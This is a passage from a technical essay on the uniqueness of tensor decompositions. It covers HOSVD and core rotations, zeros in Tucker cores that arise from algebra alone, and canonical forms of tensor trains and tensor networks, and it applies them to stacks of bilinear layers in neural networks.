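Take again the tensor u ⊗ u ⊗ (1, 1) + v ⊗ v ⊗ (1, 2) with u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1). Its HOSVD has the input vectors (0.80, 0.59) and (0.59, −0.80) and the output vectors (0.50, 0.87) and (0.87, −0.50). The slices of the core are, to two decimals,

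(5.25, 0.00; 0.00, 0.58) and (−0.01, 0.21; 0.21, 0.12),

with a semicolon between rows. The singular values differ in every mode, so this answer is unique up to signs, but it contains neither u nor v. With u and v as the input basis and (1, 1) and (1, 2) as the output basis, the same tensor has a superdiagonal core with two ones. No rotation leads from the first description to the second, because u and v are not perpendicular.

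A layer that computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂² shows the opposite failure. Its CP decomposition is unique and has the best possible condition number, but both singular values equal 1 in every mode, so the HOSVD allows any rotation. Substituting x₂ = 2x₂′ changes the second output to 4x₂′². The singular values are then 4 and 1, which makes the HOSVD unique, so its uniqueness can depend on the units of the input.

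De Lathauwer and colleagues treat orthogonality as a basic assumption of the model and call only the ordering of the slices a convention. Assuming orthogonality is reasonable for measured signals, but for a layer that follows a learned embedding it is also a convention, because lengths and angles on the bond are arbitrary.

Pearce and colleagues use a shorter variant for bilinear layers when they have no output directions to start from. They flatten the two input modes into one, so the symmetrised tensor S becomes a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives

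S = Σ σᵢ uᵢ ⊗ Qᵢ,

where the uᵢ are perpendicular output directions and each Qᵢ is an interaction matrix, which they split further into eigenvectors. In the example with u and v, the leading eigenvector of the first Qᵢ is about (0.80, 0.59), again a mixture of the two.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, the most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. The second separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe, and Pearce and colleagues did not find the results particularly easier to interpret than those from analysing each digit separately. They expect the method to be more useful with more output classes. There seems to be little reason to use it for ten digits, since the classes already have meanings and the method mixes them.

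### Rotating towards a simple core

Psychologists usually choose the rotation afterwards, so that the result is easy to read. A core with few large entries is easier to interpret because fewer combinations of vectors matter. Rotations leave the sum of the squared entries unchanged, so one can look for the rotation that concentrates this sum in as few entries as possible. Three-mode quartimax does this by maximising

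Σ_pqr g_pqr⁴

over rotations of all three modes. Consider a layer that computes

y₁ = (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 and y₂ = √2x₁x₂.

The slices of its core are (0.71, 0; 0, 0.71) and (0, 0.71; 0.71, 0). The squares of the entries add up to 2 and the fourth powers to 1. The HOSVD cannot help here, because all singular values equal 1. Rotate the inputs to p = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and q = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the outputs in the same way. Then

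(y₁ + y₂)/√2 = p² and (y₁ − y₂)/√2 = q².

The new core has two ones and six zeros, so the fourth powers of its entries now sum to 2. No rotation can give a larger sum, because in this example no entry can exceed 1 and the squares always sum to 2. Quartimax recovers the CP decomposition here only because the vectors in each mode are perpendicular.

Quartimax belongs to a larger family of criteria. For a matrix with m rows and entries x_il, orthomax maximises

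Σ_l [Σ_i x_il⁴ − (γ/m)(Σ_i x_il²)²].

Setting γ = 0 gives quartimax, and γ = 1 gives varimax, the most popular criterion in factor analysis. The second term discourages solutions in which one column takes most of the total. Kiers (1997), in *Three-Mode Orthomax Rotation*, applies the criterion to the core flattened in each of the three directions and maximises a weighted sum of the three values. His algorithm rotates one mode at a time and repeats until the criterion stops increasing. It can stop at a local maximum, but in his simulations more than nine out of ten random starts reached the best known value.

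Kiers tested the method on measurements of ten chemical variables at six stations along the river Meaudret on four occasions. A 3 × 3 × 3 core explained 77.6 percent of the variation, compared with 73.5 percent for a CP decomposition with three terms. Three-mode varimax increased the number of the core's 27 entries that were below 0.2 in size from 12 to 20, and reduced the number above 0.5 from six to five. After rotation, the largest entry corresponded to extra pollution at the second station in the autumn, and another to the water being warmer in summer than in winter.

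One can instead rotate the core directly toward superdiagonal form, but this works badly when the tensor has a simple core of another shape. Kiers gives an example of a 3 × 3 × 3 core with four ones and 23 zeros. Rotating it as close as possible to superdiagonal form produced eight nonzero entries, while three-mode varimax left it unchanged. Oblique rotation allows more freedom because the new basis vectors need not be perpendicular, but Kiers and colleagues report that oblique rotation to superdiagonal form tends to give ill-defined solutions.

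Simplifying one part of the decomposition can also make another part more complicated. When Kiers applied varimax to the river's three factor matrices instead, two of them became simpler but the core became much more complicated. The tensor doesn't determine whether the vectors or their interactions should be sparse, so one has to choose.

### Zeros from algebra alone

A sparse core looks like a discovery about the data. It need not be one, because invertible changes of basis can create many zeros in almost any core of certain shapes. Murakami, ten Berge and Kiers (1998), in *A Case of Extreme Simplicity of the Core Matrix*, prove this for P = QR − 1. For a 5 × 3 × 2 core the construction is as follows:

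1. Flatten the core into a 5 × 6 matrix and change the basis of the first mode so that the five rows are perpendicular and have length one. Up to sign, exactly one unit vector y is perpendicular to all of them.
2. Write the six entries of y as a 3 × 2 matrix. Its singular value decomposition supplies rotations of the second and third modes after which y has only two nonzero entries.
3. The five rows now span all the vectors perpendicular to this y. Choose a new basis for that space, made of four coordinate vectors and one vector with two nonzero entries.

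The resulting core has six nonzero entries and 24 zeros. In the paper's numerical example, the nonzero entries are four ones, −0.52 and 0.85. The construction works for any 5 × 3 × 2 core of full rank, including one filled with random numbers. For a 15 × 4 × 4 core, a similar construction makes 92.5 percent of the entries zero. Murakami and colleagues call such simplicity "merely an artifact" and suggest using it as a baseline for judging other solutions.

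Rocci and ten Berge (2002), in *Transforming Three-Way Arrays to Maximal Simplicity*, extend the result to more shapes. For 3 × 3 × 2 cores they use simultaneous diagonalisation, which leaves four nonzero entries out of 18 if the eigenvalues are real and five if two of them are complex. They also show that a core can be simplified by simplifying a complementary core, whose slices span all the matrices perpendicular to the original core's slices. Simplifying a 4 × 3 × 10 core through its 4 × 3 × 2 complement leaves 14 nonzero entries out of 120. For several shapes they prove that no change of basis can produce more zeros.

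Introducing these zeros can make the vectors nearly parallel. Rocci and ten Berge cite an example by Murakami in which this happened as the core reached extreme simplicity. Such a decomposition would be uninformative and sensitive to small errors.

How serious the objection is depends on the shape of the core. An invertible n × n matrix has n² entries, but n degrees of freedom only rescale the basis vectors and create no zeros. Changes of basis can therefore give a generic P × Q × R core at most

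(P² − P) + (Q² − Q) + (R² − R)

zeros. For a 3 × 3 × 3 core the limit is 18, which is the number that Kiers and colleagues reached in experiments (they could prove 16). For the symmetrised tensor S of a bilinear layer with n inputs and m outputs, both input modes must use the same matrix, so the limit is (n² − n) + (m² − m) of the mn(n + 1)/2 independent entries. With 512 inputs this gives:

| Outputs | Independent entries | Most zeros for a generic layer | Share |
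|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262,656 | 261,634 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 1,313,280 | 261,722 | 19.9% |
| 512 | 67,239,936 | 523,264 | 0.8% |

With two outputs, simultaneous diagonalisation makes nearly every entry of the core zero, so a sparse core is not evidence of structure in the layer. With 512 outputs, a change of basis can zero less than one percent of the entries, so a core with 90 percent zeros would be a real finding about the layer. Sparsity is weaker evidence if the core is first reduced to a few directions per mode, because a change of basis can then zero a larger share of the entries. In a general 10 × 10 × 10 core, it can zero up to 270 of the 1,000 entries.

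In practice, rotation produces small entries rather than exact zeros. After rotation, the river core had 20 entries below 0.2. Three rotations in three dimensions have nine angles in total, so they can guarantee at most nine exact zeros. The larger number of small entries suggests real structure, but 12 entries were already below 0.2 before the rotation. A fairer comparison would apply the same rotation method to random cores of the same shape and size.

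The position of the zeros also matters. Rocci and ten Berge point out that a pattern with few zeros can still be a real restriction if a change of basis cannot produce zeros in those positions. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) instead prescribes a pruning pattern and rotates the core of a language model's attention weights so that more of its magnitude falls on the entries that pruning keeps. The rotation leaves the uncompressed weights unchanged, and the resulting zeros reflect the prescribed pattern.

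A sparse core can be uninformative even when it makes the vectors unique. Kiers and colleagues study 3 × 3 × 3 cores in which only the three diagonal entries and the six entries with three different indices may be nonzero. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the vectors are then unique up to order and scale. Rocci and ten Berge ask whether one can always reach this pattern. Counting parameters shows that this is often possible. The three 3 × 3 matrices contribute 18 parameters, since nine of their 27 entries only affect scale, and the core contributes nine. The total is 27, the number of entries in a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor. If the parameters are unique, tensors of this form fill a region of positive volume, so a tensor chosen at random has a positive probability of having such a core. Its vectors would be unique because we require the answer to have a particular form, as with eigenvectors.

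### When a rotation recovers real factors

Statisticians long objected to varimax on similar grounds, because every rotation of the factors fits the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that this objection depends on assuming that the factors are Gaussian. By a theorem of Maxwell's, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation, so with any other distribution it may be possible to find the right rotation from the data.

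In their model, the expected data matrix is ZBYᵀ, where each row of Z holds the hidden factors of one observation. B need not be diagonal, so this is the matrix version of a Tucker decomposition with core B. They assume that the factors are independent and leptokurtic, which means that their kurtosis κ exceeds the Gaussian value of 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable, after subtracting its mean, divided by its squared variance. Heavy-tailed distributions are leptokurtic, and so is any variable with finite fourth moments that is zero more than five sixths of the time but not always. For example, a variable that equals 1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and is otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/p.

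A short calculation shows why varimax then works. Let Z₁, …, Z_k be independent factors with mean zero, variance one and kurtoses κ₁, …, κ_k, and mix them with the entries of a unit vector a. The average fourth power of the mixture is

3 + Σ_j a_j⁴(κ_j − 3).

A rotation consists of k perpendicular unit vectors, and varimax maximises the total over all of them. If every κ_j exceeds 3, the total is largest when each vector has a single nonzero entry, so each rotated factor equals one of the original factors up to sign. If every κ_j equals 3, the total is the same for all rotations. Rohe and Zeng also prove that the estimates converge to the true factors for large, noisy data matrices.

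They illustrate the method with 300,000 *New York Times* articles and a vocabulary of 102,660 words. In plots of one principal component against another, the articles form streaks extending from the origin at various angles, and varimax rotates the streaks onto the axes. The psychologist Louis Thurstone recommended looking for such streaks in the 1940s. If the points instead fill a disc evenly, there is little reason to prefer one rotation over another.

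This approach also removes the arbitrary inner product. Suppose each row of the data matrix contains a network's activations at a bond for one input. Changing the basis of the bond multiplies the matrix by X on the right, which does not change its column space. Varimax starts from perpendicular columns that span this space, so keeping all the components gives the same factors for every invertible X. Perpendicular here means uncorrelated over the inputs. However, the factors now depend on the data as well as the function. Keeping only the leading principal components would also make them depend on X again.

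The theorem supports sparse factors but not sparse cores. Rohe and Zeng rotate Z and Y without trying to simplify B, whereas Kiers rotates the river data to simplify the core. The theorem also does not directly cover varimax applied to weights, because the rows of an input factor matrix might correspond to pixels, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent observations.

Independence is a strong assumption for features too, since features that tend to occur together violate it. The method also gets harder as the factors approach a Gaussian distribution or become more numerous. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines both cases. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) keeps the assumption of independent leptokurtic factors but finds the rotation one row at a time.

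Other results replace the assumption about distributions with restrictions on the factor matrices. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) shows that the factors can be unique if they are non-negative and sparse enough and the core satisfies certain rank conditions. For intuition, suppose that for each column of A, some row is nonzero only in that column. If AX is also non-negative, X has no negative entries. If AX also has such rows, X⁻¹ has no negative entries either. A non-negative matrix with a non-negative inverse can only reorder and rescale columns, so X cannot mix the columns of A.

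*When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (2013) proves uniqueness for a class of Tucker decompositions with structured sparsity, including cases with more topics than words in the vocabulary. The proof relies on topics that persist over several words, which gives access to higher-order statistics. Sparsity may also determine the factors only partly, and *Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation* (2026) studies which of their properties one can recover when the factors themselves are not unique. With rotations alone, *Orthogonal eigenvectors and singular vectors of tensors* (2025) obtains uniqueness up to signs for special classes of tensors whose structured cores are less restricted than diagonal ones.

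Trained weights usually have both signs, so the non-negative results do not apply to them unless the training changes. Sparsity is a more plausible assumption, but it depends on the choice of coordinates. It makes sense for pixels or words, whereas on a bond between two layers a vector that is sparse in one basis is usually dense in another.

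## Gauge freedom and canonical forms of tensor trains and tree networks

A Tucker core has as many modes as the tensor, so at high orders it becomes too large to store. For example, three stacked bilinear layers of width 256 compute polynomials of degree eight, and their tensor has eight input modes, one output mode and about 5 × 10²¹ entries. Physicists who study many interacting particles need tensors of much higher order, which they store as networks of small tensors joined by bonds. The weights of a deep polynomial network already have this form. The basis of each bond is arbitrary, and physicists use canonical forms to choose it.

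### Tensor trains

The simplest such network is a chain. A tensor train writes each entry of a tensor with d modes as a product of matrices,

T(i₁, …, i_d) = A₁(i₁)A₂(i₂) … A_d(i_d).

The k-th part of the train consists of one matrix A_k(i) for each value i of the k-th index. These matrices have r_{k−1} rows and r_k columns, where r_k is the dimension of the bond between parts k and k + 1. Since r₀ = r_d = 1, the product of one matrix from each part, taken in order, is a single number. Physicists call a tensor train a matrix product state.

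For any invertible matrix X,

A_k(i)A_{k+1}(j) = (A_k(i)X)(X⁻¹A_{k+1}(j)),

so one can change two neighbouring parts without changing the tensor. Take G = e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the coordinate vectors in two dimensions. One train for G has the rows A₁(1) = (1, 0) and A₁(2) = (0, 1), the matrices A₂(1) = diag(1, 0) and A₂(2) = diag(0, 1), and the columns A₃(1) = e₁ and A₃(2) = e₂. If X has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the first part becomes (1, 1) and (0, 1). In the second part, A₂(1) happens to stay the same and A₂(2) becomes the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (0, 1). The new train still gives 1 for the entries G(1, 1, 1) and G(2, 2, 2), and 0 for the other six.

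Each bond therefore has r_k² redundant parameters. *High-dimensional extreme eigenvalue problems* (2026) subtracts them from the number of entries in the parts to get the dimension of the set of tensors with given bond dimensions,

Σ r_{k−1}n_k r_k − Σ r_k²,

where n_k is the dimension of the k-th mode. A train with six modes of dimension 10 and bonds of dimension 5 has 1,100 entries, of which 125 are redundant. The full tensor has a million entries.

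### The canonical form as an algorithm

Cutting a bond splits the modes into two groups. Let T_k be the tensor written as a matrix, with the first k indices labelling the rows and the others the columns. Multiplying out the parts on each side of the bond gives T_k = L_kR_k, so r_k cannot be smaller than the rank of T_k. The canonical form puts the singular value decompositions of all these matrices into a single train, without ever building the full tensor:

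1. Stack the matrices A₁(i) on top of each other and factor the result as QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length one and R is upper triangular. Keep Q as the new first part and multiply R into the second part.
2. Stack the matrices of the second part, factor them in the same way and pass R on to the third. Continue to the end of the train. Every part except the last then satisfies Σᵢ A_k(i)ᵀA_k(i) = I.
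3. Place the columns of the last part side by side and compute the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the resulting matrix. Record Σ, keep Vᵀ as the last part and multiply UΣ into the part before it.
4. Place the matrices of that part side by side and repeat the third step, moving left until every bond has its singular values.

The first sweep makes the columns of L_k orthonormal. When the second sweep reaches bond k, the rows on the right-hand side are orthonormal too, so Σ contains the singular values of T_k itself. These values don't depend on the starting train. A zero among them means the bond is larger than necessary, and one can delete the corresponding direction.

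After the first sweep, the train is in left-canonical form, and after the second it is in right-canonical form. *Les Houches Lecture Notes on Tensor Networks* (2025) also describes a mixed form, with left-canonical parts on one side of a chosen bond and right-canonical parts on the other. If we write each right-canonical part as Γ_kλ_k, where λ_k is the diagonal matrix of singular values at bond k, the whole train becomes

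Γ₁λ₁Γ₂λ₂ … λ_{d−1}Γ_d.

Vidal introduced this form in *Efficient classical simulation of slightly entangled quantum computations* to simulate quantum computers on ordinary ones. With n two-valued modes and bonds of dimension χ, it has about (2χ² + χ)n parameters. For 50 modes and χ = 20, that is 41,000, whereas the full tensor has about 10¹⁵ entries. An operation on two neighbouring modes changes only their Γ tensors and the λ between them.

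Vidal's form also makes it easy to reduce a bond's dimension. The directions on each side of the bond are orthonormal, so deleting some of them changes the tensor by exactly the square root of the sum of their squared singular values. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values gives the smallest possible error for that number of deletions at that bond.

### What remains free

The canonical form leaves the same freedom as the higher-order singular value decomposition. Evenbly (2018), in *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks*, describes it for networks: one can flip the sign of any bond direction, and apply any rotation or reflection to directions with equal singular values. (For complex tensors, unitary matrices replace rotations.)

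A bond of dimension 512 has 262,144 continuous degrees of freedom. The canonical form removes all of them if the singular values differ, but a group of ten equal values leaves 45. Exact equality is unlikely in trained weights, but when two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the tensor can rotate their directions by a large angle, much as close eigenvalues make simultaneous diagonalisation inaccurate.

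### When two trains give the same tensor

Suppose two trains represent the same tensor and every bond dimension equals the rank of the corresponding T_k. Then L_kR_k = L′_kR′_k, and the columns of L_k and L′_k are two bases of the same space. There is therefore exactly one invertible X_k with L′_k = L_kX_k. Comparing neighbouring bonds gives

A′_k(i) = X_{k−1}⁻¹A_k(i)X_k,

so the two trains differ only by a change of basis on each bond. Perez-Garcia, Verstraete and colleagues, in *Matrix Product State Representations*, prove a version that also covers trains with unnecessarily large bonds. One can bring any such train into canonical form by inserting matrices on the bonds, but these matrices may not be square. To check whether two trains are equal, one can thus compute both canonical forms and compare them, allowing for signs and for rotations within groups of equal singular values.

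Physicists often use the same matrices A(i) for every mode and close the chain into a ring, so that the entries are traces,

T(i₁, …, i_n) = tr A(i₁)A(i₂) … A(i_n).

The fundamental theorem of matrix product states covers this case. It requires the set of matrices to be injective, which means that the products of some fixed number of them span all D × D matrices, where D is the bond dimension. *Introduction to matrix-product states and tensor networks* (2026) states the theorem as follows: if two injective sets of matrices A(i) and B(i) give the same tensor, up to a phase, for all large enough n, then A(i) = ωXB(i)X⁻¹ for some invertible X and some number ω of absolute value one.

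Injectivity is a mild condition. Perez-Garcia and colleagues expect it to hold for products of about 2 ln D / ln m random matrices, where m is the dimension of each mode, or seven matrices for D = 10 and m = 2. They also prove that, for generic matrices in canonical form, agreement on a single ring is enough if the ring is longer than a bound that grows as D⁴.

The theorem fails without injectivity. Acuaviva, Makam and colleagues (2022), in *The minimal canonical form of a tensor network*, compare the diagonal matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) with the pair

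M(1), with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and M(2), with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1).

Both pairs give the same tensor for every n, with entry 1 when all indices are equal and 0 otherwise. No change of basis turns one pair into the other, because the diagonal matrices commute and the others do not. But conjugating M(1) and M(2) by diag(ε, 1) multiplies their upper-right entries by ε, so the two pairs agree in the limit as ε goes to 0. Acuaviva and colleagues prove that, in general, two sets of matrices give the same tensors on all rings exactly when they are connected by changes of basis and limits of such changes, and that checking rings of length up to D² is enough.

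### Canonical forms and CP decompositions

A unique canonical form does not imply a unique CP decomposition, and a unique CP decomposition does not imply a unique canonical form. Two 2 × 2 × 2 tensors illustrate this, which quantum physicists know, after normalisation, as the GHZ and W states. The first is G from the example above, and the second is

W = e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₂ + e₁ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁.

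Let G be the tensor of the layer with outputs x₁² and x₂². Its CP decomposition is unique by Kruskal's theorem, as *Decomposition loci of tensors* (2024) notes for all tensors of this kind. But cutting either bond of its tensor train gives a matrix with two perpendicular rows or columns of length one, so both singular values equal 1 and the basis of either bond can be rotated by any angle. The higher-order singular value decomposition of G leaves the same rotation free.

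For W the situation is reversed. If we cut the first bond, the row for e₁ has two entries equal to 1 and the row for e₂ has one. The rows are perpendicular, so the squared singular values are 2 and 1, or 2/3 and 1/3 after normalisation. By symmetry the second bond has the same values. The canonical form of W is thus unique up to signs. W has rank three but border rank two, as Bruzda, Friedland and Życzkowski (2019), in *Tensor rank and entanglement of pure quantum states*, explain in their review, and its decomposition into three terms is far from unique. Write a^⊗3 for a ⊗ a ⊗ a. For every t other than zero,

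W = (1/2t)(e₁ + te₂)^⊗3 − (1/2t)(e₁ − te₂)^⊗3 − t² e₂^⊗3.

One can check this with the corresponding polynomials, since (x + ty)³ − (x − ty)³ = 6tx²y + 2t³y³.

All four combinations occur:

| Tensor | Singular values at the first bond | Singular values at the second bond | Canonical form | CP decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Rotation free at both bonds | Unique |
| W | √2, 1 | √2, 1 | Unique up to signs | Not unique |
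| e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + 2 e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂ | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Unique up to signs | Unique |
| (e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂) ⊗ e₁ | 1, 1 | √2 | Rotation free at the first bond | Not unique |

Even when the canonical form and the decomposition into rank-one terms are both unique, they can give different directions. For the earlier tensor u ⊗ u ⊗ (1, 1) + v ⊗ v ⊗ (1, 2), the singular values at each bond are distinct (about 5.25 and 0.63 at the first, 5.28 and 0.33 at the second), so the canonical form is unique up to signs. Its directions at the first bond are those of the higher-order singular value decomposition, and neither is parallel to u or v.

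### The inner product on the open modes

The open modes of a network are the modes of the tensor itself, while the bonds are internal. Like other singular vectors, the bond directions are covariant only under rotations and reflections of the open modes. The bond dimensions are more robust because they are matrix ranks. Jacobsson points out that the usual notions of tensor rank stay the same under any invertible change of basis in each mode.

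As with the higher-order singular value decomposition, a change of units can make a canonical form unique or non-unique. For example, if we multiply e₂ by √2 in the first mode of W, both squared singular values at the first bond become 2, which introduces a rotational freedom at that bond.

Some applications give a reason to prefer a particular inner product. *Dynamic tensor approximation of high-dimensional nonlinear PDEs* (2020) builds tensor trains from functions instead of vectors and defines their inner product as an integral weighted by a chosen measure μ. For a neural network, one could define the inner product on each input mode by the matrix M of average products xᵢxⱼ over the data. The squared length of the tensor then equals the mean squared output when every input mode receives an independent example from the data. This differs from the network's mean squared output, because the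 network feeds the same x into every mode, but it would make the singular values independent of the units of the inputs.

### Trees

Everything above extends to networks without loops. In the hierarchical Tucker format, the modes of the tensor are the leaves of a binary tree. The root and each leaf have a matrix, and each inner node has a third-order tensor that joins two branches into one. With eight modes of dimension 256 and bonds of dimension 10, the format needs 26,580 numbers, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁹ for the full tensor. A tensor train is a tree whose inner nodes lie in a line, and an ordinary Tucker decomposition is a tree with a single inner node.

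Cutting any bond of a tree separates the modes into two groups, so every bond has a matrix like T_k and a singular value decomposition. *Tensor network methods with graph enhancement* (2011) describes the first sweep, which starts at the leaves and makes each tensor orthonormal, moving up to a chosen tensor at the top. A second sweep from the top down computes the singular values. *The Tensor Networks Anthology* (2017) describes the result as a simultaneous singular value decomposition at every bond, with all bond dimensions as small as possible. As in a train, the remaining freedom consists of signs and rotations within groups of equal singular values.

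The tree is also a choice. Vidal notes that his form depends on the order of the modes. For example, a fourth-order tensor with modes of dimension two, whose entry is 1 if i₁ = i₃ and i₂ = i₄ and 0 otherwise, has a train with bonds of dimension 2, 4 and 2 in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the bonds have dimension 2, 1 and 2, because the tensor is a product of two independent matrices and the middle bond now separates them. Someone who starts with only a large tensor would have to choose an order, and different orders give different bond directions.

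For a stack of bilinear layers, the architecture supplies the tree, and the algorithm of Dooms and colleagues adapts the two sweeps to it.

### Networks with loops

In a network with loops, cutting one bond can leave the network connected. That bond then has no matrix T_k whose singular value decomposition could fix its basis. Two-dimensional grids of tensors, which physicists use to model particles on a surface, have many such bonds.

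Loops also allow changes other than inserting XX⁻¹ on a bond. Let ψ_ij be the tensor obtained by cutting a bond and fixing its two loose ends to the values i and j. The original tensor is Σᵢ ψᵢᵢ, and inserting a matrix M on the bond gives Σ M_ijψ_ij. In a tree with bonds of minimal dimension, the ψ_ij are linearly independent, so only M = I leaves the tensor unchanged. In a loop they may be dependent, meaning that Σ z_ijψ_ij = 0 for some nonzero matrix z. Then M = I + cz leaves the tensor unchanged for every number c. *Truncating loopy tensor networks by zero-mode gauge fixing* (2026) uses this freedom to shrink bonds, because some values of c can make M singular.

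For example, replacing each matrix A(i) in a ring with a block-diagonal matrix that contains A(i) twice doubles every trace, and therefore the tensor. It also doubles the size of the bonds. A matrix that doubles the first copy and deletes the second can then be inserted on one bond without changing the tensor.

Evenbly proposes a rule for fixing the basis that also works for bonds in loops. He multiplies the network by a copy of itself and sums over everything except one bond. If cutting that bond would split the network, the result is a product of two matrices, one for each side, and choosing a basis in which both are the identity makes the two sides orthonormal. For a bond in a loop, he requires only that summing over one end of the bond, using its diagonal weights, leaves a matrix proportional to the identity at the other end. In a tree, this condition gives the singular value form. In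 a loop, such a basis exists if the dominant eigenvectors of a certain operator, read as matrices, have only positive eigenvalues. If the operator's dominant eigenvalue is also not repeated, the basis is unique up to signs and rotations among equal weights.

However, the weights are properties of the network, not the tensor. Evenbly gives an example of two rings that represent the same tensor up to scale. One has four equal weights on each bond and the other has two, because the first contains correlations that run around the ring without reaching the open modes. His rule selects a basis for each ring but does not show that the two tensors are proportional. He uses a separate algorithm to remove such correlations. In a test on four tensors from a model of magnetism, it reduced a bond from 16 dimensions to 4 with an error of 5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the standard method.

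*Gauging tensor networks with belief propagation* (2023) describes a method that takes less computation. It passes messages along the bonds until they stop changing, then uses them to impose Vidal's conditions on each tensor. In a tree this gives the true canonical form, but in a network with loops the conditions hold only locally, and physicists call the result quasi-canonical.

Pérez-García, Sanz and colleagues (2009), in *A canonical form for Projected Entangled Pair States and applications*, prove that if two injective tensors give the same state when repeated over a square grid, they differ only by a change of basis on the bonds. No computable canonical form can determine whether any two tensors, injective or not, give the same states on such grids. Acuaviva and colleagues show that comparing a tensor's canonical form with that of the zero tensor would decide whether the tensor gives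 zero on every periodic grid, which is an undecidable problem.

They avoid the obstacle by asking for more agreement. Two tensors count as equivalent if they give the same result on every graph that respects the directions of the bonds, and not only on grids. Within each class of equivalent tensors, they choose one with the smallest sum of squared entries, allowing limits, and call it the minimal canonical form. It always exists and is unique up to unitary changes of basis. A tensor has this form exactly when, in each direction, its two opposite bonds have matching matrices of inner products. For repeated matrices A(i) in a ring, the condition is

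Σᵢ A(i)A(i)* = Σᵢ A(i)*A(i),

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The example with M(1) and M(2) violates this condition, and its minimal canonical form is the diagonal pair, which one can reach only as a limit.

For an open train, Acuaviva and colleagues apply the same idea at each bond, choosing X to minimise the sum of squared entries of L_kX and X⁻¹R_k. The result is Vidal's form with each λ_k split evenly between the neighbouring parts, as √λ_{k−1} Γ_k √λ_k. For grids, their most accurate algorithm takes time exponential in the bond dimension, and a faster one meets the condition only approximately. *Tensor Network Methods for Extracting CFT Data from Fixed-Point Tensors* (2023) includes an iterative version for numerical work on lattices.

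Acuaviva and colleagues expect the approach to work for other networks too. On a bond between two bilinear layers, one could choose the X that minimises the sum of squared weights in the matrix D before the bond and the matrices L and R after it. At the minimum,

DDᵀ = LᵀL + RᵀR,

and only rotations and reflections of the bond remain. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, pushes towards such a balance, so trained stacks may already be close to it. But rescaling a neuron's vectors changes the balance without changing the layer's function, so the resulting basis depends on how the weights divide each neuron's scale, whereas the singular value form depends only on the tensor and the inner product on its open modes.

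## Canonical forms of trained stacks of bilinear layers

Each bilinear layer multiplies two projections of the same vector, so a stack of them uses its input many times. A tensor network cannot do this directly, because mapping a vector x to x ⊗ x is not linear (doubling x quadruples x ⊗ x). *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* (Levine, Sharir and colleagues, 2018) proves that tensor networks cannot copy vectors, and works around this by supplying several copies of the input and giving every reused vector a separate branch for each use.

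Dooms and colleagues unfold a stack of bilinear layers in the same way. Suppose three layers f₁, f₂ and f₃ sit between an embedding e and an unembedding u, the matrix that produces the outputs. In the unfolded network, f₃ appears once, f₂ twice, f₁ four times and e eight times, with a copy of the input below each e. All copies of a layer share weights. The unfolded network is a tree, so every bond has a singular value decomposition. The input also includes a constant 1, which allows the polynomial to have terms of every degree up to eight, rather than only terms of degree eight.

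### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

The algorithm takes the trained weights and returns a stack with the same structure but narrower bonds, along with the singular values at each bond. It treats each layer as a core, an h × h × h tensor that is symmetric in its two input modes, where h is the bond width.

1. Orthogonalise, from the inputs up. Flatten the core fᵢ into a matrix with h rows and h² columns, and factor it as RᵢQᵢ, where the rows of Qᵢ are perpendicular and have length one. Keep Qᵢ as the new core and multiply Rᵢ into both input modes of the next core. The embedding gets the same treatment first, and the last R goes into u. The function stays the same.
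2. Diagonalise, from the output down. Compute a Gram matrix for each bond, starting with G = uᵀu at the top, and find its eigenvectors.
3. Truncate. At each bond, keep only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply them into the cores on both sides.

To see what the Gram matrix measures, cut one copy of a bond. Everything outside the branch below the cut forms a matrix W with h columns, and G = WᵀW. The branch below is orthonormal after the first step, so the eigenvalues of G are the squared singular values of the whole tensor at that cut. W is far too large to build, but in WᵀW the orthonormal side branches cancel. Only the cores between the bond and the output remain, which gives the recursion

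(Gᵢ)_ab = Σ (fᵢ)_kac (Gᵢ₊₁)_kl (fᵢ)_lbc,

summed over c, k and l. The cores are symmetric, so all copies of a bond have the same Gram matrix and one computation per layer is enough.

A small stack shows why the second step matters. Suppose the first layer computes z₁ = x₁², z₂ = x₂² and z₃ = x₃², and the second computes z₁² + 0.01z₂². The first layer has three singular values of 1, so decomposing it alone gives all three directions equal importance. The Gram matrix at the bond above the first layer is diag(1, 0.0001, 0), which gives singular values of 1, 0.01 and 0. Deleting z₃ therefore leaves the output unchanged, and deleting z₂ changes it only slightly.

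Factoring an h × h² matrix takes O(h⁴) steps, as do the multiplications, so L layers take O(Lh⁴) steps. Dooms and colleagues consider memory the main bottleneck for wide models, because each core has h³ entries, which is about 17 million for h = 256 and 69 billion for h = 4,096.

### The error bound

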